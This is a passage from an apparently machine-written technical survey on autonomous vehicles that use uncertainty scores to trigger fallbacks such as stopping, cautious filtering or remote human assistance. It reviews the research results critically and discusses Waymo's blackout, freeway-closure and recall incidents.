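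Rahaman and colleagues propose a planner that measures a condition such as traffic density and uses a generative model to produce artificial calibration data for that condition. The planner also adds a margin in case those data are wrong. In a simulator, it had fewer safety violations than an earlier method that used fixed calibration data. The approach covers changes that developers foresee and can measure, but a measure of traffic density would not capture a new road layout.

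The vehicle's own behaviour can also break the guarantee. A car that keeps a wider distance changes how others drive around it, and *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that updating the margins can therefore change the distribution of future errors. Tests can detect a shift without showing how much of the guarantee is lost. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), standard tests detected a shift in all eight supply-chain tasks, but their results had almost no correlation with that loss (0.19 at most).

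Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, prove a guarantee that holds for any change in how the environment responds to the vehicle's actions. The vehicle follows one policy that agrees with every recorded expert action and compares it with a small set of other such policies, called validators. It stops as soon as a validator would act differently. For example, if two give-way rules both fit the training drives, the vehicle stops at the first roundabout where they conflict.

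With enough data, the vehicle rarely stops in the training environment, and in the new one it does almost as well as the expert until it stops. To choose the validators, the method needs recordings of experts in the new environment, but these do not have to include the experts' actions. Dashcam footage from a new city would be enough because it shows where people drove, even though it does not record how they steered. A developer therefore still needs data from the new conditions and may have none before the first drive. The theory limits how often the vehicle stops in the new environment only if the shift is small, and it assumes that an expert can take over at any moment without penalty.

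Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version on five simulated tasks, including three video games and a two-legged walker with weakened motors. Handing over to an expert closed 51% to 99.8% of the performance gap between the expert and a policy that never stops. The system stopped in about 2% to 6% of familiar episodes. But in four of the tasks, stopping when enough members of an ordinary ensemble disagreed worked about as well.

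The method helped little when the change did not lead to unfamiliar situations. When the researchers shoved the walker once at the start, handing over did not help, because what followed looked like the training data and nothing caused the validators to disagree.

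## Driving experiments in which uncertainty triggers a fallback

A detector that does well on recorded drives can still be of little use in a car, because acting on its alarms changes the car's speed, its path and what it encounters afterwards. Researchers have therefore connected uncertainty scores to the car's controls, mostly in simulators. The fallbacks range from taking a more cautious path to stopping completely.

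### Choosing a path that every network accepts

Filos and colleagues did this in 2020 without an alarm threshold. They trained an ensemble of the kind of network that had failed on roundabouts, and had every member rate the candidate paths. Their method, robust imitative planning, chooses the path whose lowest rating is highest:

y* = arg max_y [min_k log q(y | x; θ_k) + log p(G | y)]

Here q(y | x; θ_k) is the likelihood that network k assigns to path y in scene x, and p(G | y) is larger when the path ends closer to the goal G.

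Suppose three networks give a sharp turn log ratings of −1, −1 and −9, and all give a gentle turn −5. Both turns end equally close to the goal. The planner compares each turn's lowest rating, −9 for the sharp turn and −5 for the gentle one, and takes the gentle turn. If it compared averages instead, it would take the sharp turn (−3.7 against −5). The fallback is another path from the same networks, and it helps only if at least one network rates the dangerous path badly.

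The test used unfamiliar roads in the CARLA simulator. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the car reached its destination without an infraction. Each column covers 40 to 110 trials.

| Planner | Turns that are not right-angled | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 47.1 |
| Ensemble, highest rating | 68.6 | 75.0 | 6.0 | 50.9 |
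| Ensemble, average rating | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 | 64.5 |
| Ensemble, lowest rating | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 | 62.7 |

When the planner used the highest rating from several networks, it did worse on roundabouts than with a single network. Averaging the ratings worked about as well as using the lowest one, so the benefit of several networks does not depend on extreme caution. Even the best version failed in 58% of the roundabout trials. It had 4.3 infractions per kilometre there, compared with 6.2 for the single network, but the standard errors (1.9 and 4.7) are too large to count this as an improvement.

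### Detection and recovery scores

Filos and colleagues also proposed two measures for such tests. The detection score is the correlation between a planner's uncertainty and its infractions, measured over windows of four seconds. A planner with a high score is more uncertain shortly before it breaks a rule or crashes. The recovery score is the percentage of unfamiliar scenes that the new planner completes, counting only scenes in which planners that ignore uncertainty fail.

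We can estimate the recovery score on roundabouts from the table by comparing the ensemble with the single network, which failed in 80% of trials. If the ensemble completed every trial that the single network did, it recovered 22 of those 80 percentage points, or 28%. If none of their successes overlapped, it recovered 42 of the 80, or 53%. The true figure lies between these two, provided both planners faced the same trials. The score doesn't count new failures, so a planner could recover half of the failed scenes, fail in every scene that the old planner completed, and still score 50%.

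In 50 crashes of each planner, the variance of the ensemble's ratings was a useful warning, but the single network's ratings were not. This evidence is a correlation, however, so it does not give the false-alarm rate needed for a vehicle to act on the warning.

### Asking an expert

A second version of the planner requests a plan from an expert when the variance of the ratings exceeds a threshold. The car follows the expert's plan and adds it to the training data to update the networks during the drive. The team set the threshold on separate validation data to allow a chosen rate of missed alarms.

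The success rate rose with the number of expert plans on the tasks where the ensemble had done worst. Part of that rise may come from the expert driving the hardest stretches, since the car follows the expert's plan as well as learning from it. The expert was CARLA's rule-based autopilot, which supplies plans immediately and is always available. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that the updates need many examples and can make the networks forget what they learned earlier.

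### Measuring doubt about direction

In *Centaur*, Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger planner, Hydra-MDP, on recorded city drives. Hydra-MDP predicts a score for each of 8,192 fixed trajectories and chooses the one with the highest score. Entropy over all the trajectories would be a misleading measure of uncertainty, because many nearly identical trajectories are equally good on an open, straight road.

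The team therefore measures cluster entropy. The method draws 100 candidate trajectories, favouring those that score well on average, and sorts them into five directions from sharp left to sharp right. It adds up the predicted scores in each direction, divides by the total and takes the entropy of the five shares. The largest possible value is ln 5, or 1.61, and the alarm threshold is half of that, about 0.8. If the planner divides its scores equally between left and right at a roundabout, the entropy is only 0.69, which is too low to raise the alarm. The entropy can cross the threshold only if the scores spread over at least three directions.

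This score caught 62.8% of failures, which Sima and colleagues define as frames with a PDM score of 0. It classified 73.6% of all frames correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have classified 84.4% correctly, because 15.6% of frames were failures. The published figures imply that this score flagged about 30% of frames and that about a third of those were failures.

### A fallback that barely moves

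For each flagged frame, the fallback layer replaced the chosen trajectory with the nearest of 20 safe ones, selected for having the best average PDM score over many scenes. Short, slow trajectories tend to have the best averages because they rarely hit anything or leave the road in any kind of scene.

Without a fallback, Hydra-MDP had a progress score of 86.5 and a PDM score of 90.3, both out of 100. The table shows the results when each of four uncertainty scores triggered the fallback. Full entropy uses the 100 candidates without grouping them. Semantic entropy groups them by their predicted scores instead of their direction. KL divergence measures how much the planner's separate predictions for safety, progress and comfort disagree about which trajectories are good. The share of frames flagged is calculated from the published detection rates and accuracies. The last column shows the result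 of adapting the model instead of using the fallback.

| Uncertainty score | Failures caught | Frames flagged | Progress with fallback | PDM score with fallback | PDM score with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster entropy | 62.8% | 30% | 8.2 | 64.2 | 92.6 |
| Semantic entropy | 62.5% | 32% | 10.4 | 65.3 | 91.8 |
| Full entropy | 61.7% | 33% | 13.2 | 65.9 | 91.8 |
| KL divergence | 41.3% | 29% | 9.6 | 63.1 | 91.5 |

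The fallback made the plans safer. With cluster entropy, the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.4 to 99.7. But a PDM score of 64.2 is only slightly higher than the 58.3 (7/12 of the points) that a plan would earn by safely standing still for four seconds in every frame.

Cluster entropy caught the most failures but had a lower PDM score with the fallback than semantic or full entropy. Sima and colleagues explain that it triggered the fallback most often, and that each trigger reduces progress. The PDM formula shows how this can lower the score. Stopping gains 58 points if the original plan would have scored 0, but loses 36 if the plan was safe, comfortable and made average progress, since it would have scored 94. With only a third of alarms real, the average alarm loses about 6 points. A more sensitive detector makes the result worse unless at least 38% of its alarms are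 real. This is the same trade-off as in the cost rule for deferral, except that the PDM score sets the penalty for stopping.

However, the published numbers do not fit this explanation well. In the table, cluster entropy flagged fewer frames than semantic or full entropy, and the weakest detector, KL divergence, had the lowest PDM score. Flagging 30% of frames also could not have reduced average progress from 86.5 to 8.2, because a drop that large requires the fallback to replace the plan in at least 78% of frames. A planner that scored 0 on 15.6% of frames could average at most 84.4, but the reported average is 90.3. The detection test and the driving test therefore seem to have used different thresholds, frames or definitions of failure.

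The fall in progress itself is more reliable, because it happened with all four scores and also with an older planner, TransFuser, whose PDM score fell from 83.4 to about 60. The experiment mainly tested a fallback that ignores the scene. Filos and colleagues had a similar problem when they restricted their planner to a library of 64 typical paths. The restricted planner ran 20 times faster and did as well in familiar scenes, but did noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones.

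### Adapting the model during the drive

The alternative to the fallback is test-time training. After each frame, the software computes how small changes to the network's weights would reduce the cluster entropy. It averages these changes over the last four frames and applies one small update to the part of the network that scores trajectories. The update lowers a trajectory's isolated high score when most other candidates in the same direction score badly. In one roundabout scene, such an outlier had led Hydra-MDP to choose a left turn into oncoming traffic, and it turned right after the update.

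This raised the PDM score to 92.6, compared with 94.8 for human drivers, with almost no loss of progress. The advantage over semantic entropy is less certain than it appears in the table, because over three training runs on the official leaderboard the two methods averaged 92.1 and 91.9, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.2.

The gains looked larger on 229 difficult frames that the team selected from the same data. The score rose from 32.6 to 76.5 on roundabouts, though there were only seven such frames, and fell from 71.6 to 59.3 on 11 frames where the car had to give way, for example to pedestrians. The team searched for difficult frames partly by sorting the recordings by an existing planner's performance, citing Hydra-MDP, and almost any change to a planner looks good on frames chosen because the original did badly.

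The update lowers entropy without any information about which direction is right, so lower entropy is not evidence of a better plan. The update works when most candidates in the planner's preferred direction are sensible. Sima and colleagues show a case where the original choice was wrong but made with such high confidence that the update did not change it. The update also reduces the uncertainty score that a fallback would depend on. With semantic entropy, it increased planning time from 244 ms to about 312 ms per frame, though the team notes that most of the extra work could run in parallel.

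The PDM score covers only four seconds of simulated driving for each of these plans. In a longer test, a stopped car might resume after a second and lose little progress, or it might stay stuck.

### Uncertainty as a guide to how a model will drive

Whether such offline results predict real driving is a separate question, and uncertainty can help there too. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, weight a model's errors on recorded drives by its uncertainty:

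UWE = Σ_t β_t · E[u^γ · L_t]

L_t is an ordinary error measure, such as the absolute difference between the predicted and recorded steering. The uncertainty u is the variance over repeated passes with dropout, γ controls how much u counts, and β_t is the weight on each error measure. The idea is that an error matters more in a rare or difficult situation, where it is more likely to lead to a crash, than on an empty straight road.

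The test used 82 variants of TransFuser in CARLA, on 36 routes that averaged 1.5 km. The outcome was the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. The weighted error had a correlation of 0.69 with this score, 0.08 higher than that of the best earlier offline measure. With an ensemble in place of dropout, the correlation was 0.80.

In this test the PDM score predicted driving less well than the weighted error did, which is another reason for caution about the Centaur results. Wang and colleagues, whose results favoured the PDM score, compared eight different planners. Aich and colleagues compared many versions of one planner, some of which they had weakened by switching off up to 30% of their units. A measure that recognises weakened models well might still rank well-trained ones poorly.

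When Aich and colleagues used the uncertainty of a single model to weight the errors of all the others, the correlation was 0.67 or 0.73, depending on which model they used. This suggests that the weights do not measure each model's own doubt very closely. They may mainly identify frames that are difficult for every model of this type, which is useful for choosing test scenes but is little help in predicting whether a particular car would stop in time.

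They repeated the comparison with small robot vehicles. In short staged scenes with traffic lights and moving toys, the weighted error again predicted driving performance best. On longer outdoor routes, the weighted error predicted the success rate best, but the plain error predicted the driving score better.

### A racing car that slows down

*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) describes a real driverless racing car that slowed down according to its uncertainty. The car follows a course marked by traffic cones. A classifier uses the camera image to assign the road ahead to one of seven classes: straight, or an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right. A turn is "hard" if the track bends by more than 60 degrees.

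The team collected 1,187 images. They used 268, which show fallen cones, randomly placed cones or confusing junctions, only to test whether uncertainty rises. The other 919 show ordinary track, and the team used 735 for training and validation and 184 for testing accuracy. An ordinary network classified 67.9% of the test images correctly, a Bayesian network 56.5% and a random-set network 75.5%. The random-set network classified 14 more images correctly than the ordinary one, but their 95% intervals overlap (69% to 81% for the random-set network and 61% to 74% for the ordinary one), so the ranking of these two is uncertain.

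A random-set network can assign probability to a set of classes, such as "medium or hard left", when the image does not settle which one is right. To get a single probability for each class, the software divides the probability of each set equally among its members. If the network gives 0.6 to "medium or hard left" and 0.4 to "hard left", the result is 0.3 for medium and 0.7 for hard. The entropy of these probabilities then sets the speed:

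| Entropy | Speed |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | As requested |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | Throttle cut, car stops |

These thresholds must be in bits (logarithms to base 2). With seven classes, entropy cannot exceed 2.81 bits, which is ln 7, or 1.95, in nats (natural logarithms), so if the thresholds were in nats, the car would never slow down. However, Manchingal and colleagues give a value of about 2.5 nats elsewhere in the paper.

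In bits, the thresholds are very high. An entropy of 2.2 is equivalent to spreading the probability evenly over between four and five of the seven layouts, and 2.6 to spreading it over six. If the network gave a probability of 0.5 each to a hard left and a hard right, the entropy would be 1 bit and the car would continue at full speed.

The speed steps also do not match the seriousness of the errors. When the network mistook a hard right turn for a medium right, its average entropy was 2.45, which would reduce speed to 60%. When it made the more serious error of mistaking a hard right for an easy left, which is the wrong direction, the average was 2.31, which would reduce speed only to 80%.

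On an ordinary course, the car kept its requested speed for about the first 35 seconds, then slowed at several points and nearly stopped at some. With fallen and random cones, it slowed much more and for longer. Manchingal and colleagues conclude that the system slows down for safety where the classifier is least certain. The recordings confirm that high entropy reduces speed, but they compare only the requested and reduced speeds on one drive. They include no counts of errors or departures from the track, and no matching drive without the entropy-based speed limit, so it is unclear whether the near-stops on the ordinary course were needed.

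The classifier also does not steer. Other software locates the cones with a camera and a laser scanner and plans the path between them. The classifier could be uncertain about a bend that this software has mapped correctly, or confident when the software has missed a cone. To show that the slowdowns prevent errors, a test would have to compare the classifier's entropy with mistakes in the planned path.

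### Learning how to respond to doubt

In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) let a driving agent learn by trial and error how to respond to uncertainty, rather than follow speed steps chosen by researchers, like the five above. The agent drives 150 m along a straight road in the CARLA simulator, behind two cars that brake periodically, and controls only the accelerator and brake. Its reward is higher the sooner it arrives, with a penalty for a collision.

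The agent sees a coarse overhead map of the road, and the software sometimes removes other cars from it. Agents that trained with these gaps but received no information about them drove defensively all the time. Other agents also received a signal indicating which of four kinds of gap was present. They adapted to the situation and generally finished faster, while still taking account of the risk.

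A good uncertainty signal can thus let a car drive without being cautious everywhere. But this signal was perfect, and it gave the agent more information than how unreliable its map was. One of its values means that the nearest car ahead is missing from the map, which reveals a car the agent cannot otherwise detect. A confidence score doesn't provide this detail and is often wrong.

### Adjusting a safety filter

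A vehicle can also keep its driving policy and change how strictly another program, called a safety filter, supervises it. The filter checks each action before the vehicle carries it out and replaces any action that would leave too little room to stop. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026), the filter's strictness depends on how familiar the scene looks.

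Their policy drives a small simulated racing car from laser scans. It learned on five tracks with gentle left-hand bends, and the test used three tracks with sharper bends in both directions. An autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct the scans from the training tracks, supplies the confidence score, since it reconstructs unfamiliar scans poorly. The filter calculates the clearance h that the car would keep if it braked now, and allows only actions that satisfy

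h_next ≥ (1 − γ) · h

The parameter γ is the largest share of its clearance that the car may give up in one step. It moves towards 0.08 when confidence is low and towards 0.55 when confidence is high.

The filter assumes normal grip. In half of the tests, Borquez and Fisac reduced the friction without changing the filter, so its safety guarantee no longer held. Each table cell gives the number of crashes in 60 laps, then the mean time of completed laps.

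| Filter | Normal grip | Slippery track |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 crashes, 23.6 s | 60 crashes |
| Always strict (γ = 0.08) | 0 crashes, 31.4 s | 0 crashes, 31.3 s |
| Always permissive (γ = 0.55) | 0 crashes, 30.4 s | 10 crashes, 31.9 s |
| Set by confidence | 0 crashes, 30.2 s | 0 crashes, 30.8 s |

The always-strict filter also had no crashes, so using confidence only made the car faster, by 1.2 seconds a lap with normal grip and 0.5 seconds on the slippery track. The gain is 2% to 4%, and Borquez and Fisac call the results preliminary. The confidence-based filter still compares well with the fallback layer in Centaur, which gave up nearly all progress, because the filter responds gradually and takes account of the actual distance to the wall.

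The score cannot detect a slippery surface. It fell at the sharp bends because their shape was unfamiliar, and poor grip happened to be most dangerous there. On a track with only familiar bends, confidence would stay high on a sheet of ice and the filter would remain permissive. Borquez and Fisac state that low confidence has to coincide with the places where the filter's assumptions fail.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, avoid that dependence by measuring errors directly. They study adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. A simple model predicts the speed and distance one step ahead, and a safety filter compares each prediction with what happens. If recent errors grow, for instance because the car is heavier than assumed, the filter uses a larger safety margin. If no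 permitted action meets the margin, the car brakes as hard as its controls allow.

Each filter went through 2,400 simulated drives with different car weights, slopes and strengths of response to commands. A drive counted as safe if the gap never fell below 3 m plus the distance covered in 1.5 seconds, a total of 33 m at 72 km/h. With a filter that assumed one fixed model of the car, 74.4% of drives were safe, compared with 94.3% with the adaptive filter. No filter allowed a collision, even in the drives that counted as unsafe.

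A filter that did not adapt did better still, staying safe in 99.0% of drives. At every step it considered eight possible versions of the car and accepted only actions that were safe for all of them. Every test condition matched one of those versions in weight, slope and response, so the eight always included the right one. Adaptation might be more valuable for a change outside the eight, but the main comparison did not include one. In a smaller test, a well-chosen fixed margin was safe in 162 of 180 drives and the adaptive one in 158. The adaptive filter's clearer advantage over the eight-version filter was that it took 21% less computing time.

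### Keeping a way out

All of these systems depend on the fallback working when the alarm comes. The controller in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) plans the fallback in advance. At every step, it computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that begin with the same action. The fallback plan must not use the camera and must end in a state where the vehicle can stay safe without it. If no such plan exists, the controller has to change the normal plan.

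One of their examples is a simulated drone that has to cross a busy road. If its camera fails, it must land somewhere other than the road. The controller slows the drone before the road and lets it cross only once a safe landing on the far side is within reach. A simpler controller, which began looking for a landing place only after the camera failed, landed the drone on the road.

The main test used a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network trained only on images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. The alarm score was again the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. When heavy rain began 20 seconds into a run, the network's estimates failed immediately, and all 20 aircraft without the fallback ran off the runway.

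The team chose the alarm threshold with a form of conformal prediction. They defined a fault as an error of more than 7 degrees in heading or 1.3 m in position, and recorded the alarm score at the first fault in each calibration run. If n of the runs contain a fault, the chance that the alarm misses the first fault in a new run is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1)

where δ is a value the designer sets. With 49 such runs and δ = 0.08, the limit is 10%. For a limit of 5%, at least 20 runs with a fault are necessary, whatever δ is. The alarm score can be poor without breaking the guarantee, because a poor score simply causes more false alarms. As with other conformal guarantees, the new runs must resemble the calibration runs, so the developer needs examples of the conditions that cause the failures.

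Sinha and colleagues calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900. The rate of missed faults stayed within the limit at every setting. False alarms were close to zero even at a 5% limit. At a 10% limit, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those that stopped would otherwise have left it.

This is stronger evidence than the racing car experiment, because the team simulated what would have happened without each stop. The alarm hardly ever went off without a real fault, but up to a fifth of the stops were unnecessary because an aircraft can misjudge its position by more than 1.3 m and still stay on the runway.

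The method does not let the aircraft return to normal operation after an alarm, so a brief shower would leave it stopped on the runway.

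## Whether stopping or calling a human is safe on public roads

In the simulated runway test, braking to a stop ended the danger. On a public road, other traffic has to get around a stopped vehicle, and a human it calls for help may be busy or mistaken. Companies that run driverless vehicles have disclosed some of what happens when their vehicles stop or call for help, mostly in filings to regulators and answers to legislators.

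### The minimal risk condition

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that a vehicle enters when it cannot or should not continue its trip. The vehicle can stop in its lane or pull over. Companies typically use the term to mean pulling off to the side of the road, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven US companies.

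Braking gently, at 3 m/s², a car needs 4.6 seconds and 32 m to stop from 50 km/h. From 105 km/h, a common freeway speed, it needs 9.7 seconds and 142 m. Stopping in the lane takes no more time or distance than this, but it leaves the car in front of traffic that may be arriving at full speed. Pulling over takes longer because the car has to find a free space and wait for a gap in traffic. It also relies on the car's view of the next lane, and that view may be what caused the alarm. The runway controller avoided this problem by planning a fallback that did not need the camera.

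Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that if no remote specialist answers, an Aurora driverless truck would perform a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that this assumes the vehicle can get off the road without human guidance. If a Waymo robotaxi stops partly in a fast lane, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had done this only in training.

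### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance, a person answers a question or suggests a path, and the vehicle's software decides whether to follow the advice. In remote driving, the person controls the steering, accelerator and brakes. Waymo, Aurora, May Mobility, Nuro and Zoox say their staff do not drive vehicles remotely. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. An operator can take over when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less and then drive it at up to 10 mph.

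The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a transmission delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels 4.2 m at 50 km/h, or 1.3 m at Tesla's speed limit. The companies' average one-way delays ranged from 100 ms to at least 300 ms, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 ms. No federal standard limits delay in remote assistance.

In remote assistance, the time a person needs to look and answer matters more than the network delay. In a letter published with Interiano's, Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 ms for its US centres and 250 ms for those abroad, but says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. A car at 105 km/h covers 29 m per second. Remote assistance is therefore too slow to prevent an imminent collision, and Waymo says it isn't meant for that.

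Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. None of the seven companies disclosed how often their vehicles receive human help, so outsiders cannot work out how many extra requests the staff could handle.

The human who is called can also be wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey describes a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies had all said their software would ignore dangerous advice. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the robotaxi and its assistant together must be acceptably safe. The cost rule for deferral is consistent with this, since it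 counts the fallback's errors as well as the model's.

Waymo's letter says a car asks for help in ambiguous situations where more context may be useful, even if it could proceed confidently. The letter names no uncertainty score or threshold, so researchers cannot use Waymo's incidents to judge any of the measures they have tested.

### Handing control to a person in the car

A car with a licensed driver on board can hand over control. Filos and colleagues allowed four seconds for the takeover, measured from the alert until the driver is in control. A car at 105 km/h covers 117 m in that time. A driver who has been reading may need longer to understand the scene. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins its own emergency stop. At 105 km/h, the car covers about 290 m in those ten seconds.

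A driver may take the wheel before understanding the problem, or may not respond at all, so the car still needs a way to stop by itself. The warning also has to come early. If the uncertainty score rises only three seconds before the car leaves the road, the driver cannot get ten seconds of notice. Robotaxi passengers are not expected to drive, so a robotaxi has to rely on its own manoeuvres and remote help.

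### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities commission that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that they may cross, and wait for the answer. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service about an hour later.

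Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. It also reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits the remaining 4% of stops.

Waymo's cars also successfully handled 7,000 dark traffic signals, according to a company figure quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Waymo says not all the long stops happened at dark signals, but even if they had, there would have been one long stop for every four or five signals handled successfully.

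According to SFCTA, stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

Waymo said its cars generally recognised the dark signals. Asking for confirmation was reasonable for a single car, but it failed when many cars asked at once. Philip Koopman, a self-driving vehicle safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The shortage of assistants is consistent with his view, although the cars were designed to wait at junctions for an answer.

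Such a system can fail quickly when requests exceed its capacity. Suppose 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. At 100 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. At 200 a minute, the queue grows by 60 every minute, and after five minutes a new request has to wait more than two minutes. That delay makes the fallback much worse, even though the assistants are as accurate as before.

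Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. Both changes address the load on the human assistants, which a car cannot detect from its camera images.

### Closed freeway lanes

In Waymo's freeway incidents, the opposite failure occurred: the cars kept driving into closed sections of road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing by Waymo to the US road-safety regulator, describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

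According to the filing, the software in the May events failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The filing does not specify which cause applied to which car. A score for unfamiliar scenes might help with the first cause but would be less useful against the second, because a car that recognises the construction zone can still choose the wrong path.

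Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also enabled more remote assistance for cars that enter these zones. Public freeway trips resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

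Wilkins' *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) reports from a later recall notice that the problem came back, with at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November, and a few days later three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. However, Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November. If these are the same three cars, one of the dates is wrong, and it is unclear whether the update failed to prevent the incident or came after it.

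California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo said the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume freeway trips. The company also suspended freeway trips in its other markets. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that safety problems had already halted its freeway trips in California once in 2026.

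On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that 4,488 vehicles were affected, the whole fleet. The wording Wilkins quotes on the closed lanes, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid", covers both perception and the choice of path, so it is unclear which one failed. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo was still developing a fix for the closed-lane problem when it announced the recalls.

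### Police signals, school buses and floods

According to Rivers, the second November recall concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. This suggests the cars stopped at first, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether they then lost sight of the officer, misread a gesture or gave priority to something else.

A Waymo car made a similar error near a school bus in September 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* records that the car slowed to 5 mph for the bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The car evidently reacted to something but did not wait long enough. A fallback therefore needs a rule for when to end, which may have to be stricter than the rule for when to start. Most experiments on deferral test only whether the alarm goes off in time.

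A car can also detect a danger but choose too weak a fallback. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a May 2026 recall of cars that, on faster roads, might slow down without stopping after detecting a flooded lane they could not safely cross.

The cause is less clear in another incident that California cited. On Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan suggests in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the software could not interpret a novel situation. That is plausible, but the car may instead have recognised the patrol vehicles and treated them as ordinary slow traffic. It should have slowed down and stayed behind them, since a sudden stop in a freeway lane could have created a new danger.

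### Blocked emergency responders in Texas

Texas tightened its robotaxi rules in June 2026 after robotaxis blocked emergency responders. The rules require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). A robotaxi that stops in an ambulance's way does harm, but the blockage alone does not show whether the robotaxi failed to recognise the emergency, recognised it and chose a bad place to stop, or was waiting for remote help.

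An emergency response plan can reduce the harm in all three cases, for example by giving firefighters a quick way to get the car moved. San Francisco officials said at the March hearing that Waymo had once taken almost an hour to respond.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that, over their first 127 million fully autonomous miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. The figure is the company's own, but it covers a lot of driving and reflects the effects of any fallbacks used during those miles. Waymo also describes the November recalls as standard steps in its safety approach.

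The crash rate does not capture all the harm from stopping, since a car can block an ambulance without crashing. It is also an average over mostly ordinary driving, so it can hide poor performance in rare scenes. Wilkins's account describes 11 closed-lane incidents over about six weeks, or roughly one for every two million miles at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in February. But most of those miles were probably nowhere near a closed lane. Measuring accuracy in these scenes would require knowing how many closed lanes the cars encountered and avoided, which the published accounts do not give.

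### What a deferral costs

The cost of a deferral varies not only with the scene but also with how many other vehicles need help and which fallback the car chooses. For each fallback k, the expected cost is

c_k(x, n) + f_k(x)·C

where n is the number of other vehicles waiting for help, f_k is the error rate of that fallback, and C is still the cost of an error. The vehicle should choose the lowest of these totals and r(x)·C, the expected cost of acting on its own judgement.

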